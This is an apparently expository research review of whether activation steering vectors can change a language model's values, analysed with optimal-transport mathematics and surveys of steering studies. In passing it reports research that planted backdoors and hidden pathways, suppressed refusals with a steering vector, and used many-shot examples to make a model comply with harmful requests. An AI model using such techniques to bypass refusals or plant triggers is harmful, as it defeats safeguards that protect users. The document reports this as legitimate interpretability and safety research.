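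The optimal coupling in the toy model is the same before and after the shift. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds in general for finite clouds. It defines a new distance as the smallest Wasserstein distance that any shift can achieve, and proves that this is a true distance between shapes. The paper's aims were unrelated to language models (one was to find thunderstorms with similar patterns), but when the Wasserstein distance uses squared distances, the new distance is exactly what remains after applying the best steering vector.

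Wang and colleagues also warn that for powers of the distance other than the square, the best shift need not be the difference of means. Suppose the source has points at 0, 0 and 3, and the target has all its points at 0. The difference of means is $-1$. Shifting by $-1$ raises the total distance from 3 to 4, so leaving the points alone is better. The same shift lowers the total squared distance from 9 to 6.

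The derivation also holds if distance weights some directions in the hidden-state space more than others. Such weighting may be needed because later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others, while ordinary distance treats them all alike. If we replace $|x|^2$ with $x^\top M x$, where $M$ is a positive definite matrix, the cross term is still zero for the same reason. The sizes of the two terms change, but the best shift is still the difference of means, and it still can't reduce the shape term.

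### Two Gaussian distributions

For most pairs of distributions the shape term has no simple formula. Gaussian distributions, which are bell-shaped clouds, are an exception, because their mean and covariance determine them completely. The covariance $\Sigma$ is the matrix that records how widely a distribution spreads in each direction and how its coordinates vary together. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are Gaussian with covariances $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\nu$, and $\mu$ has some spread in every direction, the optimal map is

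$$T(x) = m_\nu + A\,(x-m_\mu), \qquad A = \Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_\mu^{1/2}\,\Sigma_\nu\,\Sigma_\mu^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}.$$

The map centres the cloud, reshapes it with the matrix $A$ and moves it to the new mean. The squared distance is

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = |m_\mu-m_\nu|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_\mu+\Sigma_\nu-2\big(\Sigma_\mu^{1/2}\,\Sigma_\nu\,\Sigma_\mu^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

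where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is the squared Bures distance between the covariances.

If the covariances are equal, the bracket in the formula for $A$ becomes $(\Sigma^2)^{1/2} = \Sigma$, so $A$ is the identity matrix. The covariance term is then zero, and the map reduces to

$$T(x) = x + (m_\nu-m_\mu).$$

This is difference-of-means steering with $\alpha = 1$. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) conclude that such steering implicitly treats the two clouds as Gaussians with the same covariance, and they model the clouds as mixtures of several Gaussians instead. They also note that Singh and colleagues had derived the map with the matrix $A$ from a least-squares problem. But by the identity for means and shapes, a shift reaches the target whenever the target is an exact copy of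 the source in another place, even if the clouds aren't Gaussian.

Real distributions of activations may not be shifted copies of each other, even roughly. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) reports different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences in a two-billion-parameter Google model. Adding a steering vector can match the mean of a target distribution, but it leaves the covariance unchanged. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the mean has 4,096 entries and the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct ones.

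In one dimension the matrix $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations, and the squared distance is the squared difference of means plus the squared difference of standard deviations. Take a source with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0, 1)$, and a target $N(3, 0.25)$, whose standard deviation is 0.5. The squared distance is

$$3^2 + (1-0.5)^2 = 9.25.$$

The optimal map is $T(x) = 3 + 0.5x$, which sends $-1$, 0 and 1 to 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The best shift adds 3, which sends them to 2, 3 and 4 and leaves a squared Wasserstein distance of 0.25 to the target.

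The shift removes 97% of the squared distance, but the shifted cloud is still twice as wide as the target. About 32% of its points lie outside the range from 2 to 4, compared with 5% of the target's points. One shifted point in 22 lies below 1 or above 5, compared with about one in 16,000 for the target. If a model behaves oddly when its hidden states are far from any it normally produces, the remaining 3% could matter more than its size suggests.

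Two distributions can also have the same total variance and still differ in shape. Suppose a two-dimensional source has variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the target has 1 and 4, with the same mean. The best shift is zero, which leaves a squared distance of $(2-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$. A quarter turn would carry the source onto the target with a mean squared displacement of 10. The optimal map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, with a mean squared displacement of 2, which agrees with Hamm and Korzeniowski that a rotation is never optimal.

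The Gaussian formula, applied to the means and covariances of any two distributions, gives a lower bound on the squared distance between them. Researchers can therefore calculate the covariance term from recorded hidden states to find the least squared distance that even the best steering vector must leave. The actual remainder may be larger. For example, a standard Gaussian and a distribution with half its mass at $-1$ and half at $+1$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the lower bound is zero, but the actual squared distance is about 0.40 and no shift can reduce it.

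### When half the points are already right

In the last example, half the source points are at $-1$ and half are at $+1$, while all the target points are at $+1$. The source could represent a model that already gives honesty the right weight on half of its prompts. The optimal map moves the points at $-1$ by 2 and leaves the others where they are. Half the points move a squared distance of 4 and half move 0, so the squared distance between source and target is their average, 2.

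The source has mean 0 and the target has mean 1, so the best shift is 1. The table compares a shift of 1 with no shift and with a shift of 2, which is just large enough to correct the points that were wrong.

| Edit | Points end at | Squared distance left | Share of points at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | −1 and +1 | 2 | half |
| Shift by 1 | 0 and +2 | 1 | none |
| Shift by 2 | +1 and +3 | 2 | half |
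| Optimal map | +1 | 0 | all |

Shifting every point by 1 halves the squared distance, more than any other constant shift does. But it moves the wrong points only halfway and pushes the points that were already right to $+2$. Shifting by 2 corrects every wrong point but also moves every right one by 2.

Squared distance and the share of correct points thus rank the shifts in opposite ways. Which ranking matters depends on how the rest of the network responds to a hidden state at 0 or at $+2$. If behaviour changes gradually along this axis, moving a point from $-1$ to 0 may improve it, but the overshoot to $+2$ may roughly cancel that improvement. If the model acts honestly at every position above, for example, $-0.5$, the shift by 1 makes it honest on all its prompts, even though none of the points match the target.

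## What a constant shift changes and what it leaves alone

A steering vector can close the gap between two means, but it can't change the shape of a distribution. This suggests a short argument that steering vectors can't change what a model values:

1. When a model's values change, the distribution of its hidden states changes.
2. A faithful edit carries the old distribution onto the new one.
3. A constant shift does this only if the two distributions have the same shape.
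4. They don't have the same shape.

The claim about constant shifts is a theorem, at least at the layer where the vector is added. The other three premises are open to doubt, but the conclusion is still partly right. The reason is easiest to see in a model with only two values.

### Doubling the weight on honesty

Suppose a model often has to choose between an honest reply and a kind one, as when someone asks its opinion of a bad poem. Let $a$ be how much honesty is at stake and $k$ how much kindness is at stake. The model computes a choice score

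$$z = wa - 2k,$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to honesty. A positive score makes the honest reply likelier, and a negative score makes the kind one likelier.

The main assumption of this simplified model is a linear read-out, meaning that the later layers compute $z$ as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, $z = r\cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state then changes $z$ by the same amount, $\alpha\,(r\cdot v)$, in every situation.

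The linearity assumption is exact at the end of a transformer because, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, the gap between the log-probabilities of two possible next tokens is linear in the final hidden state. In the middle layers, the assumption is an approximation. Xu and colleagues used a linear read-out to model how steering changes a model's preferences, but they had to let the effect weaken as steering moved hidden states away from those the model normally produces.

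Suppose we try to raise the weight on honesty from 1 to 2 with a vector that adds 3 to every score.

| Honesty at stake, $a$ | Kindness at stake, $k$ | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 1, shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shift is exactly right in the top row. It is too large when little honesty is at stake and too small when a lot is. In the bottom row nothing is at stake, yet the shifted model still leans strongly towards the "honest" reply, like the model that tells a user their holiday plans are dull.

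At weight 1, honesty wins when $a$ is more than $2k$, so one unit of kindness offsets two units of honesty. At weight 2, honesty wins when $a$ is more than $k$, so one unit of kindness offsets only one unit of honesty. After the shift, honesty wins when $a$ is more than $2k - 3$. This threshold is 3 lower than at weight 1, but each extra unit of kindness still offsets two units of honesty.

The shifted model therefore favors honesty too much when $k$ is below 3 and too little when $k$ is above 3. At $a = 10$ and $k = 8$, the intended score is 4, but the shifted model scores −3 and gives the kind reply. A bigger shift would still leave errors. When $a = 1.5k$, the original score is $-k/2$ and the intended score is $k$, so a shift of $c$ gives the wrong reply whenever $k > 2c$. Raising $c$ also makes the model blunter wherever little is at stake.

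Doubling the weight adds $a$ to the score, which is 3, 1, 6 and 0 in the four cases. The constant shift that best approximates this is the average, 2.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 5.25, the variance of $a$. If $a$ were close to 3 in every case, a shift of 3 would be a good approximation. A vector that researchers made and tested on situations with similar stakes could therefore seem to reproduce the change in weight when it doesn't.

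### A measured parallel

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in real models, although their experiment concerned evidence and not values. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They then asked a new question and measured the probability that the model would answer in character. They repeated this with a difference-of-means vector for the character at various strengths $m$.

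In their account, the examples are evidence about which character the model should play, and steering changes how likely each character was to begin with. The log-odds of an answer in character after $N$ examples are

$$b + s\,m + \gamma N^{q}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $s$ is how strongly the vector acts, $\gamma$ is how much the examples count, and $q$ is below 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. Steering adds a constant, which changes how many examples the model needs before it switches character but doesn't change $\gamma$.

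As a made-up example, let $b = -8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $q = \tfrac12$. The unsteered model reaches even odds after 64 examples. A vector that adds 4 to the log-odds reduces this to 16, but each example counts for as much as before.

The formula assumes that steering doesn't change the weight of the examples, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at held-out steering strengths and 0.97 with the switching points. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, so individual prompts may have departed from a constant shift. The formula also failed at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini.

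### Whether the shapes differ

In the poem example, doubling the weight on honesty raises the variance of the four scores from 1.25 to 4, so the two distributions differ in shape. The different spreads that Rodríguez and colleagues measured for toxic and non-toxic sentences also suggest a difference in shape, as do the clusters that Abdullaev and colleagues model. Makarov notes in *One Vector or Many?* (2026) that their evidence for distinct regions comes from the last tokens of harmful instructions, not from toxic text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the differences between paired examples largely cancel in the datasets where steering works worst.

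The evidence so far compares two kinds of text in one model, but the argument needs a comparison of the same kind of text before and after a model's values change. The closest research is on fine-tuning, and some of it contradicts the premise. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generalise surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. In many of these cases, the LoRA adapter essentially added a constant steering vector, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Steering vectors trained from scratch had the same effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the analysis to models fine-tuned to write insecure code or to get a user to say a particular word.

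So training sometimes shifts hidden states by a nearly constant amount, and the new behaviour can reach subjects far from the training examples. Under the four tests, this is good evidence of reach but weaker evidence about trade-offs, because a shift of 3 in the poem example also affects every subject but doesn't change the exchange rate. If fine-tuning does change an exchange rate, the linear model predicts that the adapter's effect will vary with the stakes.

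Wang, Engels and colleagues found that adding the same vector on every prompt was enough to give a model a backdoor, making it misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. This is hard to explain with a plain shift. The vector and the trigger together might push the score past a threshold that neither could reach alone. Or later layers might respond to the vector differently when the trigger is present.

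### How later layers can transform a shift

A vector is constant only at the layer where the code adds it. The attention and MLPs in later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. In principle, this is enough to defeat the argument altogether.

Suppose that in the poem example $a$ is never more than 10, and that the hidden state has another entry, $c$, which is normally 0. A neuron in a later layer computes

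$$\max(0,\; a + c - 10)$$

and adds the result to the score. As long as $c$ is 0 the neuron outputs nothing. Now add a steering vector that raises $c$ by 10 on every prompt. The neuron's output becomes $a$, and the score becomes $2a - 2k$. In the four cases this gives 4, 0, 4 and 0, exactly as if the weight on honesty had doubled.

A constant shift can therefore change an exchange rate if the network already contains machinery for the new rate and the vector activates it. This is plausible because language models can write in the voice of many characters, including scrupulously honest ones. But the method for making the vector would have to find one that activates the right machinery, and that vector could only select among dispositions the model can already produce.

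Nonlinearity can also make a shift behave erratically. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with three neurons whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural hidden states:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
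| Class B after the shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) |

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class B state gives a positive score, so the steering works by the usual measure. In case 2, it works through the first neuron, which is also active for one of the natural class A states. In case 1, it works entirely through the third neuron, which is inactive for all four natural states and so plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

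Nonlinearity is a reason to measure the rate at which a steered model trades one value for another, rather than deduce it from the steering vector. Bigelow and colleagues found an additive fit, which suggests that moderate steering often acts like a constant shift, but they tested characters one at a time and never set two values against each other.

### Directions that later layers ignore

Requiring an edit to match the whole distribution is too strict, because some differences between hidden states don't affect later layers. Suppose the later layers in the three-dimensional toy model respond only to the first two coordinates. Then the steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7) have identical effects, even though the second moves every hidden state far from the target.

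Only the directions that later layers respond to matter. Along those directions, the distribution's shape may differ from the target's much less, or not at all, in which case a constant shift would be enough. This doesn't help in the poem example, because the later layers respond to the score itself, and the score's variance goes from 1.25 to 4.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that ignored directions are plentiful. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each output score responds to each entry of the hidden state. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

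$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which makes infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

The algebra is right, but $J$ is different for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output on all prompts, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another. The output also has far more entries than the hidden state, so $J$ need not map any direction exactly to zero. To show that it maps some directions nearly to zero, they measured how many directions the hidden states of 200 prompts vary along, and found about 60 out of 4,096 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. But 200 points can't vary along more than 199 directions, and a direction along which natural hidden states barely vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath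 acknowledge that they didn't directly check whether directions with little variation also have little effect.

They also tested the idea on outputs. They made difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the Llama model and a smaller Qwen one, added random vectors at right angles to them, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. Another test compared the difference of means with the first principal component, which often pointed in quite a different direction, yet the scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were closer to opposite than to parallel (a cosine of −0.54), but the scores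 differed by only 0.19. This result is hard to interpret, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

The results were different for the raw output scores. In this test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the output scores by 113, and the extra vector, which should have done nothing, moved them by another 118. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the extra vector moved the scores between 54% and 105% as far as steering had.

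Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a vector at right angles to the steering vector has less effect than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the effect was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. But replacing a vector with a random one of the same length changes the hidden state by about 1.41 times that length, while adding a right-angled vector of that length changes it by exactly that length. We'd therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model ignored no part of the added vector.

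The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that different vectors can score similarly on a classifier for one trait while changing the output in different ways. The exceptions were agreeableness and truthfulness, which is the closest of the five traits to a value. On prompts like those used to make the vectors, the vectors' scores on both differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

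Even the narrower conclusion is a problem for anyone trying to make a faithful change. Two vectors might do equally well on every honesty test a researcher runs but produce different behavior in situations nobody tested. The researcher couldn't tell from the scores which vector, if either, acts on whatever the model uses to weigh honesty.

Two sets of hidden states can also have the same effect when no direction is ignored. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares adding a token to the prompt with steering a token that is already there. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Steering the existing token can change both its weight and the information it supplies, so a suitable vector can reproduce the extra token's contribution. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the head's matrices, such a vector gives exactly the same head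 output as adding the token. The proof covers one layer at a time and holds all other hidden states fixed.

The vector that achieves this depends on the hidden state of the token that receives the output. The same vector also works for hidden states that differ from that one only in certain directions. If they differ in other directions, the error can grow in proportion to the distance. In the experiments, the match was generally less accurate for longer prompts. A paragraph explaining how to balance honesty against kindness would therefore probably be harder to imitate across many situations with one vector than a single added word would be.

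### When two groups of situations swap places

Matching the distribution of scores is also not enough. Suppose half of a model's prompts come from sales chats and half from people asking about their health. A score of +1 means the model is honest, and −1 means it isn't. At first it is honest about health and dishonest in sales, but then its values change and it does the reverse. The distribution of scores is the same before and after the change, with half at +1 and half at −1.

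Half the scores are at +1 and half at −1, both before and after the change of values. The two distributions are identical, so their means are equal, the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, and the optimal map leaves every point where it is. Yet the model's behavior has reversed in both groups. This refutes the premise that a change of values always changes the distribution, at least for a distribution of scores. It also shows that an edit that does nothing can match the new distribution exactly and still be wrong on every prompt.

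If hidden states record the subject of a conversation as well as the model's leaning, the two groups would sit in different places. Suppose sales is at 0 and health is at $L$ on a second axis. The points $(0, -1)$ and $(L, +1)$ then have to become $(0, +1)$ and $(L, -1)$, so the starting and target distributions are no longer the same. The faithful change moves every point by 2 along the honesty axis, for a mean squared distance of 4. Moving each point to the other subject without changing its honesty score gives a mean squared distance of $L^2$. The optimal map is therefore the faithful one if $L$ is more than 2, but it turns sales chats into health chats if $L$ is less than 2. The difference of means is zero in both cases, so no steering vector would help.

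The poem example has a similar problem, though the change is less drastic than a reversal. The optimal map reproduces the distribution of scores exactly but gives half the cases the wrong score. In ascending order, the four scores are −2, −1, 0 and 1 at weight 1, and 0, 0, 4 and 4 at weight 2. Because the map keeps the scores in order, it moves the case with the most honesty at stake from −2 to 0, when the faithful score is 4, and the case with nothing at stake from 0 to 4, when the faithful score is 0.

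This problem goes away if the hidden state holds $a$ and $k$ as separate coordinates. The map that doubles $a$ and leaves $k$ unchanged is the gradient of the convex function $a^2 + \tfrac12 k^2$, so by Brenier's theorem it is the optimal transport map, and it treats each case correctly. Whether matching distributions is a good guide therefore depends on what information the hidden states at the chosen layer contain.

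The choice of layer also matters because training could change $w$ by altering only the weights in the last few layers. The hidden states at layer 13 would then stay the same for the same text, even though the model's values had changed.

### Hidden states that no prompt can produce

Another objection to steering is that it puts a model into states it could never reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Because a model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, it can receive only finitely many prompts, and the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The paper shows that, with probability 1, a steered hidden state is not one of these points.

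The proof builds on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. For a steered prompt and an ordinary prompt, the squared distance $g$ between their hidden states is a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, $g$ is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the weights has probability zero of hitting. A single setting of the weights where $g$ isn't zero is enough to rule out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one.

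They do this for random steering vectors and for the difference of means, which needs a separate construction because it depends on the same weights as the hidden states do. They also consider a vector designed to make a steered state coincide with a natural one. With this vector, the two sequences of states almost surely diverge again at the next token.

The proof assumes that training started from random weights and took finitely many steps, and that the computer works with exact real numbers. Real computers round, so exact coincidences are possible in practice, although experiments on a version of one model with four-bit weights gave similar results. For the difference of means, Mishra and colleagues also assume that the prompts on each side vary in length and that no position holds the same token in all of them. Strictly speaking, chat formats violate the second condition because they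 begin every prompt with the same marker, although Mishra and colleagues say that all practical datasets meet their assumptions. A different construction would probably avoid this problem.

The experiments used three models of up to about a billion parameters, with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that makes the model talk like an evil character. An algorithm called SipIt can recover a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural hidden states, but failed at the first token on steered ones. When Mishra and colleagues made it accept the nearest token instead, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The model gave ordinary, unsteered replies to the reconstructed prompts.

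Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that imitate steering. They put up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often complied, but adding examples moved its hidden states further from those produced by steering. A prompt and a vector can therefore lead to similar behaviour through different hidden states. They take this as evidence against the unified account of Bigelow and colleagues. It is if the account describes hidden states, but a formula for behaviour can be accurate even when the two methods work differently inside the model.

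An edit can be faithful even if it produces hidden states that no prompt can reach. The theorem applies to a shift of any size, including one a millionth as long as a normal steering vector, which would have no noticeable effect on behaviour. Retraining a model to be more honest would almost certainly give it hidden states that no prompt produced in the old model. Whether a change is faithful depends on how the model acts, and a model with new values may well need states the old one never had.

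The distance between steered and natural states could matter, but Mishra and colleagues leave that for future work. Training has shaped later layers' responses only to hidden states that occur naturally. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) warns that editing methods that assume linearity tend to produce corrupted hidden states and less fluent text, and proposes steering within a learned model of natural hidden states. The three-neuron example from Grant and colleagues shows a subtler danger. They extend it with a number from the surrounding context that can change the verdict to a third class, C. The number must exceed 1 to do this on natural hidden states, but only 0.75 on the shifted state in case 1. A test in which the number stays below 0.75 would not detect the problem.

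However, distance from natural states is a poor way to find such cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all their test prompts, then ran about 1.4 million interventions, including difference-of-means shifts. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions had succeeded only through a planted pathway. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, which tended to produce hidden states closer to natural ones than the others did.

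In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen deliberately prevented the intervention from using the directions the model normally uses. Their check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is new, so the true shares could be higher.

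## How reliably steering vectors change behaviour

The same steering vector affects different inputs differently, because later layers combine it with the rest of the hidden state. Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. An average improvement could mean that every answer shifted slightly towards the intended behaviour, or that some shifted a lot while others shifted away from it. A vector that shifts many answers away from the intended behaviour hasn't given the model a stable disposition.

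### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report the effect on each example separately. They used difference-of-means vectors to steer two chat models, a 7B Llama 2 and a 14B Qwen 1.5, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which consist of questions that a language model wrote to probe another model's character and opinions. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the trait. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

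Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, so the vector made the desired answer less likely. In datasets with low median steerability, the questions often fell into two clusters. This happened with the questions about taking a smaller reward sooner, a preference that Hundia and colleagues later steered successfully in a different model.

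The answer letters partly explain why steering worked better on some questions than others. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the trait so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. Even so, the models were easier to steer when the trait's answer had one particular letter, which varied by dataset. This bias and a similar one for "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

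A constant shift should produce some effect like this. With a linear read-out, as in the poem example, a constant vector changes the gap between the scores for A and B by the same amount on every question, say by 2 in favour of A. The trait gains 2 when A stands for it and loses 2 when B does. Each letter stands for the trait half the time, so the average effect is zero and half the questions move the wrong way. A vector can succeed on such a dataset only if later layers combine it with the prompt's information about what each letter means. The datasets where steering works well show that later layers can do this, while those where nearly half the questions move the wrong way look much like the linear case.

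Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when a system or user message encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although the effect was smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem for changing a model's values, since the aim is usually to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

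### What predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the hidden states. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 on 36 datasets from the same collection, using 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

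They found two useful predictors. One is how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction, measured by their cosine similarity with the steering vector. The other is how well the vector separates the examples with the trait from those without it. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the two groups along the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations, the separation is

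$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}.$$

Both higher agreement and better separation went with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

Braun's longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the typical length of a paired difference with the length of the steering vector. The ratio was about 2 in the datasets that steered best and more than 4 in those that steered worst, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. We can turn these ratios into squared distances. The mean squared difference between paired examples equals the squared length of the steering vector plus whatever is left after the shift. At a ratio of 2, the shift removes at most a quarter of the total, and at a ratio of 4 at most a sixteenth. In the three-dimensional toy model, it removed 5 out of 6.33.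 (The optimal coupling may match points more cheaply than the original pairs do, so the difference in shape could be smaller than these leftovers.)

Along the steering vector, though, the two groups had similar shapes in both the easy and the hard datasets. Adding the vector moved one group roughly onto the other even where it failed to change the answers reliably. This is a real case of the problem in the sales and health chats example, where matching distributions didn't guarantee the right behaviour in each situation.

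### Whether the linear form is to blame

Braun concludes in the thesis that a constant shift is often too simple to approximate how a model represents a behaviour. The shorter paper claims only that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Poor data, the wrong steering strength or a badly chosen direction could also explain some of the failures.

A dataset meant to test one trait may mix several. The paired differences would then point in different directions even if the model represented each trait along a single line. Tan and colleagues raise this possibility, and also found that datasets that were hard to steer in Llama tended to be hard to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77). This could be because both models represent the same behaviours in complicated ways, or because the same questions are bad for both.

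Having too few examples is a less likely cause of unreliable steering, because in most datasets a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs.

Braun and colleagues tested whether better prompts would make steering more reliable. They made vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors from the same dataset ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly best. Datasets that were hard with one type were generally hard with the rest. The thesis treats this as evidence that better training data can't solve the problem. But all seven types use the same questions, so if a dataset mixes several traits, every version of it will mix them too.

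The experiment also casts doubt on whether agreement between the paired differences causes good steering. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more closely, and with two of the prompt types, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full data. Yet the resulting vectors steered no better. Perhaps the instruction added much the same difference to every pair, regardless of whether that difference affected how the model chooses its answer. Agreement can therefore predict which datasets will be easy to steer even if increasing it doesn't make steering work. Braun acknowledges in the thesis that its findings are correlational.

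A wrong strength could easily make an effect too small, but it is a less natural explanation for reversed effects. When the added vector is small, its direction determines whether it helps or harms a given answer, so changing its strength doesn't reverse the effect. Braun also found that the lengths of the paired differences varied about as much, relative to their average, in easy datasets as in hard ones, so a single strength should suit both about equally well.

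A better direction might still exist. The thesis reports that two standard classifiers found directions that separated the examples almost completely, even in the hardest datasets. This is weak evidence that the behaviours have a simple linear representation, because Braun fitted these directions to 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions and then tested them on the same points. With so few points in so many dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

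The evidence shows that steering with the difference of means often fails on these datasets. Another constant vector might still work, and a more flexible map made from the same data might also fail.

### Persona vectors

Multiple-choice questions are an artificial test of character, and much of the more recent work uses free text. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The method needs only a written description of the trait, which a language model turns into instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and into a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards answers that don't match their instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for the two sets of remaining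 answers.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracting a steering vector may correct an unwanted change in character that fine-tuning has introduced. The book also describes how researchers can use the vector without steering, by tracking how far hidden states lie along it and treating a rise as a warning.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors capture something stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they remain informative across pretraining checkpoints and after later stages of training, although the analysis concentrates on cases where steering had a positive effect. The vectors can also be fairly specific. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness made the model more careless, a related trait, but this side effect was only 18% as large as its effect on nervousness.

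How much steering harms the quality of a model's work seems to depend on the model. *Persona Matters* (2026) measured how persona vectors changed the quality of short answers to school questions, as rated by another model. Steering towards a trait changed the average normalised score by 0.172 in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters but by only 0.021 in one with 32 billion, and no effect in the larger model was statistically significant. Answers about literature changed more than factual answers about science. Larger models may keep their competence better under steering, or the vectors may have had less effect on them.

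### Fifty behaviours and thirty-six writing styles

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used the persona-vector method on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They made each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies expressed the target behaviour. For comparison, they also prompted the same model to behave that way. The table gives average scores for four of their five categories.

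| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

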